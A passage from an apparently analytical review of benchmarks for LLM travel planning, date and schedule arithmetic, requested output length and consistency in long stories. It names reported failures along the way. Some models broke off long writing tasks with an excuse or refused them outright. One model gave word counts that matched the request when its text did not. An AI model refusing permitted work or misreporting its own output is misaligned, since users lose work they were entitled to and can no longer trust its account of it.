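The last system behaves like Model B. It returns a plan only if it can satisfy every commonsense constraint, so its micro and macro rates are identical. LLM-Modulo always returns a plan, and its mistakes are spread across many plans. FAFT passes all the commonsense checks more often than LLM-Modulo but meets the user's own conditions less often, so its final rate is lower.

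The rates can even rank systems in opposite orders. In the same table, a system called RLP beats another called PMC on both micro rates, 95.3% to 86.1% on commonsense and 62.6% to 49.8% on the user's conditions, but PMC produces perfect plans more often, 30.0% to 25.0%. The table contains at least one error, so its small differences may be unreliable. In the sole-planning half, one system's final pass rate (43.3%) is higher than its commonsense macro rate (35.0%), which is impossible.

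### The best scores now

Later systems score far above 0.6%. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) reports a system that solves all of the validation requests and 99.9% of the test requests. It also reports 98.9% and 97.0%, respectively, for an earlier system that translates each request for a formal solver. In the two-stage setting, *Behavior Forest* reaches 91.7% on the validation set. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on validation, but only 80.0% on the hard requests.

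Scores are much lower when the model has less supporting software. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) raised the final pass rate on the validation set from 23.3% to 44.4% by using several cooperating agents. *HiMAP-Travel* reaches 52.65% on the test set with a specially trained model of only 8 billion parameters. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) includes the simplest recent run, in which DeepSeek-v4-flash alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The model passes 81.6% of commonsense checks, while 19.1% of its plans pass all eight and 15.3% are entirely right. GPT-4-Turbo got 0.6% entirely right with the same kind of loop, so the models have improved, but much of the progress towards 100% comes from systems built for this kind of task.

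### Who decides whether a check passes

These rates all assume that each check is accurate. The most predictable checker is ordinary code that reads a plan in a fixed format. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents submit trips through a form and compares every entry with an invented but consistent database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. No language model scores the plans, so the same plan always gets the same score.

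Code can still apply a bad rule. A budget check, for example, must add up the costs itself. *TravelEval* (2026) describes an itinerary with a budget of 3,000 RMB and a stated cost of 2,930 RMB, whose items add up to 5,420 RMB. A program that read only the stated total would pass it. A rule may also fail to capture what people want. In *TREK*, a booking suits a family with children if its record lists one of the facilities that the designers linked to families, so a hotel that is very good for children fails if its record omits them.

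TravelPlanner's agents write their itineraries in ordinary prose. GPT-4-Turbo extracts the flights, hotels and meals, and scripts then check them. This lets the agents write naturally, but the extraction can introduce errors. GPT-4-Turbo could garble a hotel's name, making a real hotel look invented, or fill in a detail that the plan left out. Qi and colleagues criticise TravelPlanner's scores for depending on this step. Such errors affect whole-plan success more than partial credit, because one garbled name can fail an otherwise perfect trip.

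A judge model can decide things that code can't, such as whether a paragraph describes an art gallery. *MemoryRewardBench* tested 13 models on choosing the better of two candidates, and 800 of its pairs involve long-form writing, with *LongGenBench* among the sources. The researchers produced the worse candidate by altering the instructions, for example by dropping important constraints. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly in 87% of these pairs, Gemini 3 Pro in 79% and Llama 3.3-70B in 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet Llama 3.3-70B matched people on all 300 of Wu and colleagues' labelled cases, each of which asked one question about one passage. The two tests differ in more than length, but the contrast suggests that a judge is much more reliable on small questions.

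Three further results from *MemoryRewardBench* support the same conclusion. On long-form writing, judges' accuracy rose as the researchers put more of the constraints into the instructions, peaked at about a quarter of them, and then levelled off or fell. When both candidates reached a correct result and differed only in the quality of their intermediate steps, judges tended to prefer whichever came first. Once the material passed 32,000 tokens, most judges gave inconsistent verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the candidates. A long *LongGenBench* plan is about that length, so splitting plans into single parts was sensible, but a judge that sees one floor at a time can't detect contradictions between floors.

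### Scores fitted to expert opinion

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that only 22.4% of users of Trip.com's trip planner ticked the kind of detailed conditions that earlier benchmarks assume and check plans against. Another 39.3% gave little more than a destination and a duration, and 38.3% wrote a request in their own words. The figures come from more than 300,000 requests to the planner, and most of the group work at Trip.com, a travel company.

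Their score gives a plan −3 if its format is broken and 0 if it breaks common sense, for instance by visiting a museum when it is closed. A plan that passes both checks gets 2, plus points for quality (a sensible pace, sights that are close together) and for matching the user's preferences. To set the weights, the researchers had 203 travel experts compare pairs of itineraries that had passed both checks. Three experts judged each of 1,468 pairs, and the researchers searched for the 13 weights that best reproduced the majority's choices.

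The fitted score agrees with the experts on 60.29% of pairs, only ten points above chance. The experts' choices are hard to match, since any two experts agreed on just 71.69% of pairs. A judge model with no fitted weights, asked to choose between the two plans, reached 60.09% at best, and the 95% interval for the fitted score's accuracy on validation data runs from about 53% to 67%. The calibration therefore adds little measurable accuracy. Its practical advantage is that it scores one plan at a time, while the judge compares two.

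Qu and colleagues also removed every component of the score that depends on a language model. For requests with structured preferences, the remaining rules ranked the systems almost as the full score did (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order). For free-form requests the correlation was −0.07, so the rules alone did not predict the full ranking. Removing only the language model's judgment of whether the plan fulfils the request had nearly the same effect, so the score for free-form requests depends on that one judgment.

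### All or nothing

Qi and colleagues argue that a trip is feasible only if every condition holds at once, so a plan should get credit only if it meets them all. A trip with one impossible connection fails however good the hotels are, but an average score would let the hotels make up for it. On tasks where a good plan exists, GPT-5.6, the best of 15 agents, produced a perfect one 46.2% of the time, and the median agent did so 6.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 booked only real flights, hotels and attractions in 94.9% of tasks, produced a physically possible plan in 86.3%, and met all of the traveller's needs in 50.7%. The average of these three figures is 77%, far higher than the 46.2% of tasks in which the whole plan succeeded.

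A third of the 800 tasks have no solution, and the right answer is to refuse and name the reason. GPT-5.6 did this 97.0% of the time. Its headline score of 46% excludes these tasks, and including them would have raised it to about 63%.

But most of the failed checks are not impossible connections. GPT-5.6 failed on the travellers' unstated needs in 53.7% of the tasks where these applied, and its next most common failure, on travel times, occurred in 13.3%. A task counts as failed whether the plan has a flaw, such as a hotel without a facility that the family never asked for, or an invented flight that ruins the holiday. *WorldTravel* and *TripScore* instead require a plan to meet every condition that could ruin the trip if broken, and give partial credit on the rest. That seems right to me in principle, though it gives whoever sorts the conditions a lot of influence over the result.

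All-or-nothing scoring also hides progress. In the first two-stage test by Xie and colleagues, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a final pass rate of 0%, but Mistral-7B delivered a plan for 7.0% of requests and passed 4.8% of commonsense checks, while GPT-3.5-Turbo delivered 91.8% and passed 57.9%. This is also a problem for training, because a score that is always zero doesn't show which attempt was better. Qu and colleagues therefore trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on the rule-based part of their graded score. Experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan to this model's in 70.1% of comparisons before training and 47.7% after. When Trip.com tested the trained model with real users, they accepted 16.1% of its itineraries, compared with 7.35% for the commercial model it replaced.

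Defenders of strict scoring can answer that a benchmark can publish both strict and partial scores. *LifePlanner* (2026), a benchmark of geographic planning, reports a strict pass rate that falls from 89.4% on the easiest level to 40.2% on the hardest, along with separate component scores that help to diagnose partly correct answers. Partial credit can also suggest progress where there is none. In the TravelPlanner results, the cost-minimising program passed 72.0% of commonsense checks without producing a single usable plan.

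The other objection is that the checks can be wrong. If a checker wrongly failed 1% of checks at random, a flawless planner would score 99% per constraint, but only 87% on whole plans with 14 checks and 61% on plans with 50. These grading errors could be mistaken for a limit of the model.

Qi and colleagues provide a reference solution for each of their 800 tasks, and every one gets a perfect score from the scoring code. Fifteen annotators rated the reference itineraries for realism, at 4.25 out of 5 on average. The perfect scores show that every task can be solved, but not that every good plan passes, because a different and equally sensible itinerary might still break a rule that is too narrow. TravelPlanner has similar protection. Its 20 annotators' plans counted only if they met every constraint in the evaluation script, and one system solved 99.9% of the test requests, so almost all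 of them have a solution.

Qi and colleagues also relaxed the pass mark from 1.0 to 0.95 on every property, and no agent's result changed by more than one task. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the properties are pass or fail, and under their budget formula a score of 0.95 allows an overspend of only about 1.3%. A more direct test would be to have people read the plans that fail exactly one check, since a single grading error could change the whole-plan result for those plans.

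## Working out dates and durations

A check set depends on the request having one correct reading, but rules about time often have several. The model also has to work out which positions in the plan these rules refer to, which may be why Wu and colleagues found periodic events the hardest. Similarly, it has to convert a date such as 6 November to a week number before adding it to a weekly plan.

### A class every four weeks

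Suppose a year-long plan has 52 weekly parts, and the user wants a class every four weeks from week 10. Class k then falls in week 10 + 4(k − 1). Week 52 is 42 weeks after week 10, and 42 / 4 = 10.5, so ten more classes fit after the first, for a total of 11. Someone who only divides 42 by 4 and rounds down gets 10, which is the number of gaps between classes.

1 January 2018 was a Monday, so week w began on day 7(w − 1) + 1 of the year. Week 10 began on day 64, which was 5 March because January and February had 59 days in total. Each later session is 28 days after the previous one.

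| Session | Week | Monday of that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 March |
| 2 | 14 | 2 April |
| 3 | 18 | 30 April |
| 4 | 22 | 28 May |
| 5 | 26 | 25 June |
| 6 | 30 | 23 July |
| 7 | 34 | 20 August |
| 8 | 38 | 17 September |
| 9 | 42 | 15 October |
| 10 | 46 | 12 November |
| 11 | 50 | 10 December |

The same arithmetic converts a date to a week number. In 2018, 6 November was day 310, so 44 full weeks and one day came before it. A birthday on that date therefore falls in week 45.

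### What the rule leaves open

A person could reasonably interpret the request for the class, or a looser version of it, in other ways. If the check set contains the 11 weeks above, those interpretations get very different scores.

| Reading | Weeks with a class | Checks passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks, with the first class in week 10 | 10, 14, 18, ... 50 | 11 |
| First class four weeks after week 10 | 14, 18, 22, ... 50 | 10 |
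| Four free weeks between classes | 10, 15, 20, ... 50 | 3 |
| "Monthly", on the first Monday of the month | 10, 14, 19, 23, 27, 32, 36, 40, 45, 49 | 2 |
| One class moved to week 15, and later ones counted from there | 10, 15, 19, ... 51 | 1 |

"Monthly" and "every four weeks" are easy to confuse, but they give different plans. The four-weekly class meets twice in April 2018, on the 2nd and the 30th, and 11 times from March to December. A monthly class would meet 10 times in that period.

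The last row could easily arise in practice because 2 April 2018 was Easter Monday. If the teacher postpones that class by a week, the next one could be in week 18, as first planned, or in week 19, four weeks after the postponed class. The request doesn't specify which. A model can make the same shift by accident if it writes one class a week late and then counts from that class. It then fails all later checks, as with the gardens that start one floor late.

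Formal notation can still leave a schedule ambiguous. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025) writes "every other Friday" as a repeating Friday with a step of 2. This expression fixes the weekday and the interval but not the first Friday, so two people could both follow it, start a week apart, and never have a date in common.

Ranges are similarly ambiguous about whether the endpoint counts. Wu and colleagues count both ends, but *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of calendar arithmetic, excludes the endpoint. By that rule, the headquarters on floors 32 to 39 would have seven floors instead of eight.

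Under the international standard, ISO 8601, weeks start on Monday and week 1 contains the year's first Thursday, so week numbers depend on the weekday on which the year starts. In 2018 this agrees with counting in blocks of seven days from 1 January. In 2021 the two differ, and 6 November falls in week 45 by the simple count but week 44 by the standard. A year is also at least one day longer than 52 weeks, so 31 December 2018 falls outside that year's 52 full weeks.

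A model that plans to the hour must also handle time zones and clock changes. When the clocks go forward, 1:59 is followed by 3:00, and when they go back, some times occur twice. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* therefore lets a model answer that no such time exists, or give both times. On its 500 realistically worded questions, GPT-5-nano got 73.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Both are small models, so the strongest ones would probably score higher.

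### Adding 250 days

*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) tests basic date operations both separately and combined in one question. In Translation, the model rewrites a messy date, such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45", in a standard format. In Add-250, it gives the date 250 days after another. Event Planning requires both skills. The model is given a start date and an event date, both in messy form, and says whether someone who needs 250 days to prepare will be ready in time. Guessing yes or no would be right half the time.

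GPT-5 scored 89% to 98% on Translation, depending on the prompt, while the best of six conventional date-reading programs scored 36%. The table gives the range of scores, in percent, across prompt styles on the other two tests. For Event Planning, it separates prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning from those that don't. Each score comes from one run of 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

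| Model | Add-250 | Event Planning, no steps requested | Event Planning, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24–100 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 97–100 | 99–100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91–95 | 98–100 | 97–100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 54–68 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67–85 | 50–62 | 98–99 |
| GPT-5 | 88–97 | 60–71 | 75–86 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39–80 | 48–51 | 47–49 |

Claude Opus 4.5 did barely better than chance until the prompt asked for its reasoning, and then it made no mistakes. It could do the arithmetic only by writing it out. GPT-4 Turbo wrote no visible steps even when asked to, and it stayed at chance. GPT-5's results are harder to explain. It was good at both basic operations but did much worse than its smaller version when it had to combine them, so something other than date arithmetic went wrong.

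Gaere and von Wangenheim conclude that models which fail at Add-250 usually miss by more than 100 days, but their breakdown supports this only for some models. GPT-4 Turbo missed by that much on 44 of 100 questions with the plainest prompt. With the same prompt, GPT-5-nano gave 60 exact answers, and the other 40 were within a day. Claude Sonnet 4 had 68 exact answers and 31 more within a day. A model that counted the start date as day one would make this kind of error, though the breakdown doesn't show whether the answers were early or late.

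The benchmark contains a similar discrepancy in an example where preparation starts on 14 April 2034 for an event on 30 November. According to the accompanying explanation, the 250 days of preparation end 19 days after the event. Adding 250 days to 14 April gives 20 December, which is 20 days after the event, so 19 is correct only if 14 April counts as the first day of preparation. The person is late either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the expected answer, "no".

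This also explains how Claude Opus 4.1 could get 98% or 99% on Event Planning with step-by-step prompts, but only 81% to 85% on Add-250. An error of one day usually doesn't change the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it does change the result of a check for an event on a particular day.

Gaere and von Wangenheim also trained small models on the same operations. A model with half a billion parameters learned to add exactly 250 days without error from 50,000 examples. Adding any number of days from 1 to 1,000 was much harder, and the model reached 93.5% accuracy only after a million examples. With the same amount of training on numbers up to 2,500, it reached 19%. The general skill matters more because a user can choose any interval. An assistant that can run code could add the days with one line, but it would still have to decide whether the first day counts.

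### Scheduling a project from a conversation

Event Planning involves a sum and a comparison but no choices. *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the best of several schedules. In each of its 600 problems, two people discuss a project with three tasks, and the model must give the earliest time at which they can finish. Half the projects fit within a day, and the answer is an hour of the day, while the rest take up to seven days, and the answer is a date.

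The conversation contains six kinds of constraint:

- how long each task takes
- which tasks must finish before others start
- the break a person needs between two tasks
- the rest a person needs after working for a certain time
- each person's normal working hours or days
- particular times when someone is unavailable

Tasks A, B and C depend on one another in one of three ways. A may come before both B and C, the three may form a chain, or A and B may both come before C. Two tasks can run at the same time if different people do them, except in the chain.

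A program generates each problem in a bare form, with names like "Task A", and finds the answer by exhaustive search. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turns it into a realistic conversation about, for example, a shock absorber for a toy truck. Code checks that the constraints are still present after the rewriting, and Gemini compares the two versions. It flagged 43 problems, which the researchers corrected by hand.

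The newest models in the published results are from spring 2025. The results include five reasoning models, as well as standard models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Gemini and GPT families, tested with and without a request to reason step by step. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Short | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2 | 14.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
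| Llama 3.3-70B, step by step | 13.0 | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 50.3 | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 58.9 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3 | 78.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1 | 85.6 | 71.4 |
| o4-mini | 76.3 | 86.4 | 81.4 |

Written reasoning matters even more here than in Event Planning, and it raised GPT-4.1 from chance level to 57.7%. Most of the better models did worse on the short problems than on the long ones, although the short problems span a seventh as much time. Little of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 28-point gap comes from the fact that guessing one of 24 hours is harder than guessing one of seven days. The short problems involve time zones and clock times, while the long ones involve weekdays and dates.

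Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96% to 100% on Add-250 when the prompt didn't ask for steps, and 98% to 100% on Event Planning, but only 71.4% on TCP. Adding days was not what held it back on TCP, though Add-250 has no time zones or working hours. Models did consistently better on chains of tasks than on problems where two people could work at once. In one case, a model gave every task to the same person, who finished at 02:00 the next day, when two people could have finished by 15:00.

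### Three disputed hours

Ding and colleagues analyse several errors in detail. In one problem, Mark and Sarah must finish a one-hour task before they can start the other two, which take two and three hours. Sarah works from 10:00 to 18:00 Central European Time, which is 9:00 to 17:00 GMT. Mark works from 8:00 to 16:00 GMT, with lunch at 11:00, and both need an hour's break between tasks. Mark can do the first task from 8:00 to 9:00, and Sarah can do the three-hour one from 9:00 to 12:00. Mark's break ends at 10:00, only an hour before lunch, so he does the two-hour task from 12:00 to 14:00. The model mistook Sarah's time zone for summer time, gave her an extra hour in the morning, and answered 13:00 instead of 14:00.

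The official answer of 14:00 is right only if nobody can pause a task for lunch. If Mark could pause his, he would work from 10:00 to 11:00 and from 12:00 to 13:00, and the model's answer would be right.

In a second, more troubling case, the project can't start before midnight GMT, but the model scheduled Sarah's first task two hours earlier and answered that the project would finish at 08:00. Ding and colleagues give 14:00 as the correct answer and attribute the error to the early start. But the constraints they print allow a schedule that ends at 08:00. Sarah works in Australia from 22:00 to 06:00 GMT and needs three hours between tasks. She can do the first task from 00:00 to 01:00 and the two-hour task from 04:00 to 06:00. Her colleague Ben starts at 07:00 and can finish the remaining one-hour task by 08:00.

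If Ben does all three tasks alone, he finishes at 14:00. The program that produced the benchmark's answer may therefore have ignored the rest of Sarah's working day because her day began before the project did. If so, the model's answer was right, though its schedule was invalid, and the benchmark marked the answer wrong.

One case doesn't show how common such errors are. Five annotators solved 50 sampled problems, and all their answers matched the official ones, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%. Errors of this kind would affect time zones where the working day spans midnight GMT, such as New Zealand's. Ding and colleagues found especially high model error rates for New Zealand and tentatively attributed them to its rarity in training data, but some of the official answers there may themselves be wrong.

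Models also scored lower when the problems were worded as realistic conversations. o4-mini got 81.4% on the conversations and 87.2% on the bare versions of the problems, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62.0% and 67.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only two points higher on the bare versions. In the shock-absorber conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash started the work on 7 September, the day of the conversation, although the speakers had agreed to start on Saturday the 11th. It got the bare version right. Gemini 2.5 Flash also used fewer reasoning tokens on the conversations, averaging about 6,000 compared with 7,400 on the bare problems.

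### Newer models and larger schedules

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports the most recent scores. It tests models on 1,132 standard scheduling problems rewritten in ordinary language, including factory schedules, projects with limited resources, nurse rotas and university timetables. The average number of constraints per problem ranges from 30 to 740 across groups of problems. Models had to output only the finished schedule and could not use tools. A schedule counts as feasible if it meets every hard constraint, even if a better one exists.

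GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 55.9% of the problems, Gemini 3 Flash for 29.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 8.9% and GPT-5.4 for 3.7%. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is suspiciously large. Sharma and Sharma generally ran models on their default settings, so part of the gap may come from differences in how much each model reasons before answering.

The factory problems are the closest to pure date arithmetic. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs one machine for a set time. Running one operation at a time and adding up the durations is easy and always gives a feasible schedule. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 96% to 100% of these problems, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 262. Those two may have tried to overlap operations to save time, as the task encouraged. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 4% of the hardest projects with limited resources.

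As in TCP, the way a problem was presented affected the result. Sharma and Sharma gave models the same problems with different names, settings, phrasing and order of constraints. Reordering the constraints had the clearest effect on how many a model broke, even though it didn't change which schedules were valid.

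## Long outputs that stop early, drift or contradict themselves

A model has to work out the right weeks for a class, keep writing until it reaches those weeks, and include the class in them. A single score may not show which of these steps failed. The table applies 14 checks to three imagined plans for the skyscraper.

| Plan | Floors written | Checks passed, of 14 | Checks passed on written floors |
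|---|---|---|---|
| Correct up to floor 39, then stops | 39 | 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reaches floor 100, but has no garden after floor 30 | 100 | 10 | 10 of 14 |
| Has every required item, but floor 50 lacks the pool mentioned on floor 1 | 100 | 14 | 14 of 14 |

The plan that stops early and the plan that loses its gardens have the same per-constraint rate, 71%, but different completion rates. The missing gardens are an example of drift, in which a model keeps writing but follows the request less and less. A grader can't find the missing pool from these numbers and has to compare floors with one another. A tower of 100 floors has 4,950 pairs of floors.

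### Obeying a requested length

The simplest test of early stopping is to request a certain number of words and count them. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 26 models and 360 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, for answers, summaries, reasoning and creative writing. Each request appeared with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and each length was phrased as "exactly", "at most" and "at least", for a total of 10,800 prompts.

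For exact lengths, let d be the written length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. The score is 100e^(5d) if the text is too short and 100e^(−2d) if it is too long. For a 1,000-word request, a text of 800 words scores 37 and a text of 1,200 scores 67. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants empirically, and penalise short texts more because a user can delete surplus words.

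Only three models averaged 60 or more on exact lengths: o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). All three are reasoning models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models follow length instructions best. The results are less clear for the six models that they tested both with and without reasoning, or alongside a closely related reasoning model.

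| Model | Score, standard | Score, reasoning | Average deviation, standard | Average deviation, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 61.3 | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 | 57.7 | 22% | 23% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 | 50.6 | 23% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 57.8 | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 44.0 | 36% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 27% | 36% |

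Reasoning raised the score in four pairs, by only 0.2 points in one of them, and lowered it in two. The average deviation grew in all six. Both would rise if reasoning made some answers almost exact while others missed by more. Claude's reasoning traces fit this explanation. The model wrote a draft, counted its words and revised it, which helped somewhat with short texts and failed with long ones.

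When asked for 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40, which corresponds to a text about 18% too short. Zhang and colleagues then requested at least 32,768 words, or roughly a model's maximum output if that was lower. Even in the longest tenth of their answers, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the target. Most of the others stopped far below their advertised maximum output, so the limit didn't cut them off.

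These failures happen partly because models misjudge how much they have written. When they had to add a word count to their answers, they tended to overestimate the length of long texts and underestimate the length of short ones. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave counts that matched the requested length even when its text did not. Models also sometimes broke off with an excuse or refused the task, and did so in more than 10% of outputs on average when the requested length was 8,192 words.

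These models date from 2025 or earlier. Word counts are also indirect evidence about plans, because a plan can be half the requested length and still contain every part. In *LongGenBench*, for example, some models reached floor 100 by writing short entries.

### The same request, five times

A model that finishes a plan once may stop early the next time. *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, from May 2026, therefore introduces a benchmark that runs every request five times and counts both words and parts. Its tasks include diaries, skyscrapers, stories, dialogues and code libraries, with 5 to 500 parts. It measures volatility as the standard deviation of the five lengths (roughly, their typical distance from the average) divided by the average.

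The next table shows results for 100 parts, where the published accuracy figures imply a target of 20,000 words.

| Model | Average words | Average parts | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 10 | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 21 | 2.2% |
| Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 41 | 55.5% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45 | 45.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks the most reliable only because it wrote two parts every time. Low volatility is therefore a good sign only if the average is also near the target.

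Models failed about half the time on requests for up to 50 parts, and every model failed beyond that. Some runs stopped early, for example after 10 of 40 parts, often with a friendly closing remark. In others, the model wrote the opening parts in order and then jumped to the last one. Skipping is easier to miss because the document has a proper ending, so a grader that looked only for the closing marker would count the plan as complete.

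The benchmark also sets conditions for particular parts, such as a first letter, a keyword or a theme. In the 500-part version, 100 parts had such conditions, and no model got more than 40 right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 got fewer right with 500 parts than with 200. These totals mix early stopping with drift, because a missing part and a part without its keyword both count as failures.

The researchers looked for the cause by measuring how much attention models paid to the request while writing a 40-part diary. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention peaked at the start of each new part for about 1,500 tokens, then fell almost to zero, and the text became repetitive. In Qwen2.5-7B, attention peaked unusually high just before the model jumped to the final part. The pattern resembles the forgotten farmers' market in *LongDPO*, but it is a correlation, and the researchers say training data or memory limits may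 contribute.

### Mistakes after a correct start

Drift is harder to demonstrate than early stopping. If a plan gets worse towards the end, an early mistake may have spoiled what came later, or the later parts may have been harder. *LongProc* (2025) offers a way to separate these causes. Each of its six tasks has a fixed procedure with exactly one correct entry at each step, so code can grade the output. In one task, the model gets a list of the only onward connection from each city and must write out the route from one city to another. Other tasks include turning web pages into tables and tracking where a character believes an object is.

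The researchers split the correct output for two of the tasks into four equal segments and had models write each segment, given the correct text of all earlier ones. Accuracy still fell in the later segments, so errors carried over from earlier text can't explain the decline. In the route task, the later steps are also unlikely to be inherently harder, because every step is the same kind of lookup.

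The full results cover 23 models and outputs of about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o's average score fell from 94.8 to 83.4 to 38.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 89.2 to 79.4 to 54.0. Longer outputs also offer more chances to slip, and the route task gives no credit for a route with one wrong step. GPT-4o got 98% of the short routes right. Since the longest routes took about 11.6 times as many tokens, a constant error rate predicts 0.98^11.6 ≈ 79% for them, but GPT-4o managed 34%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the prediction is 70% and the result was 81%. With 100 routes at each length, the predictions are rough, but they suggest that GPT-4o became more error-prone as the task grew and that Gemini did not. (The list of connections also grew, from about 1,200 to 12,000 tokens.)

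In one task, the model plans a trip through several cities with fixed dates, set lengths of stay and a limited choice of direct flights, and writes out its search, including the dead ends. Qwen2.5-32B solved 95% of the problems whose search took about 1,200 tokens and 5% of those that took about 5,300. Llama 3.3-70B fell from 86% to 12%. The longer searches are longer because the model has more decisions to keep track of.

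Some reasoning models failed this task in another way, by using up their 16,000-token limit before answering. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports this failure. A grader would see a missing or truncated plan both here and when a model stops early on its own, but a higher limit might help only the models that ran out of tokens.

### Building the answer before the request

*LongProc* can be graded reliably because each of its tasks has a single correct output, but few real writing tasks do. Xiao and colleagues instead build each task from facts that a good document should contain. For a sales report, a program generates a table of transactions, along with questions and their answers. The model writes a report in its own words from the table and questions, and a judge model checks whether the report contains the known answers. For a news article, GPT-4o writes factual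 statements in the correct house style, then versions that break the style rules. The model under test is given the flawed versions and must include them in an article in corrected form.

The answers in the sales report have to be calculated correctly, while the items in *LongGenBench* only have to be present. Another of the seven tasks, writing a long dictionary with a given entry at a given position, is closer to placing a single event in a plan. DeepSeek-R1 did best on it, scoring 60.1, while GPT-4o scored 42.8 and Qwen2.5-72B 18.8.

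Each task has 200 samples at each of four output lengths (1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 54.6, but its score fell from 63.9 on the shortest outputs to 42.3 on the longest. GPT-4o's score fell from 56.2 to 25.0.

To find out what goes wrong, Xiao and colleagues examined 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. GPT-5 labelled the failures and people checked the labels. The counts add up to 1,233 failures:

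| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Followed the easy instructions and ignored harder ones | 30.4% |
| Reasoning never ended | 17.0% |
| Followed the steps less well as the output went on | 14.0% |
| Left out required facts | 12.7% |
| Wrong length | 12.4% |
| Wrong calculation | 10.0% |
| Invented facts | 2.2% |
| Repetition | 1.4% |

In the largest group of failures, the model ignores a hard instruction. This can happen from the first line, so it is neither early stopping nor drift. The shares come from one model and would differ for a model that rarely gets stuck in endless reasoning. The list has no entry for contradictions because the checks compare the output only with the request and its source material.

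### Contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a benchmark for this problem with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. In 751 of them, the model starts from a minimal plot. In the rest, it continues an opening, expands an outline or fills the gap between a given beginning and ending.

A judge model, o4-mini, reads the story once for each of five categories (timeline, characters, the rules of the fictional world, factual details and narrative style) and extracts passages that might contradict each other. It then compares them in pairs and marks each pair as consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions and an explanation, so a person can check the verdict. In one printed case, a box of books is labelled "Donations - 1983", although a character remembers her grandmother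 giving the books away when she was in middle school in the late 1970s.

The main measure is the number of contradictions per 10,000 words. The table includes LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write long texts, and DOME, a program that has a model write from an outline, which it updates along the way.

| System | Average words | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
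| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.537 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 averaged the same number of contradictions per story, but GPT-5 wrote seven times as much. A model can therefore look consistent just by stopping early, so a fair comparison has to report length as well.

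Factual details (names, appearances, numbers) and the timeline were the two largest categories of contradiction for almost every system. Factual details accounted for more than half of GPT-5's contradictions. The conflicting passages were, on average, 31.0% of the story apart for contradictions about geography, 29.7% for dates and seasons, and 23.8% for quantities. In a 9,000-word story, 30% is about 2,700 words. The average distance for sudden changes of narrative perspective was only 4.7%.

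The checker's counts are probably too low. To test it, Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker flagged 622 passages, of which 550 were planted errors. If it is equally accurate on natural errors, the true counts are about 1.6 times the reported ones. Two professional web novelists found far fewer errors than the checker, though the paper gives their total as 171 in one place and an average of 138.5 in another. They read all 200 stories in two days for a dollar each, so they may not have read carefully. Even so, a user who skims a year-long plan will probably miss most of its contradictions.

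### From stories to plans

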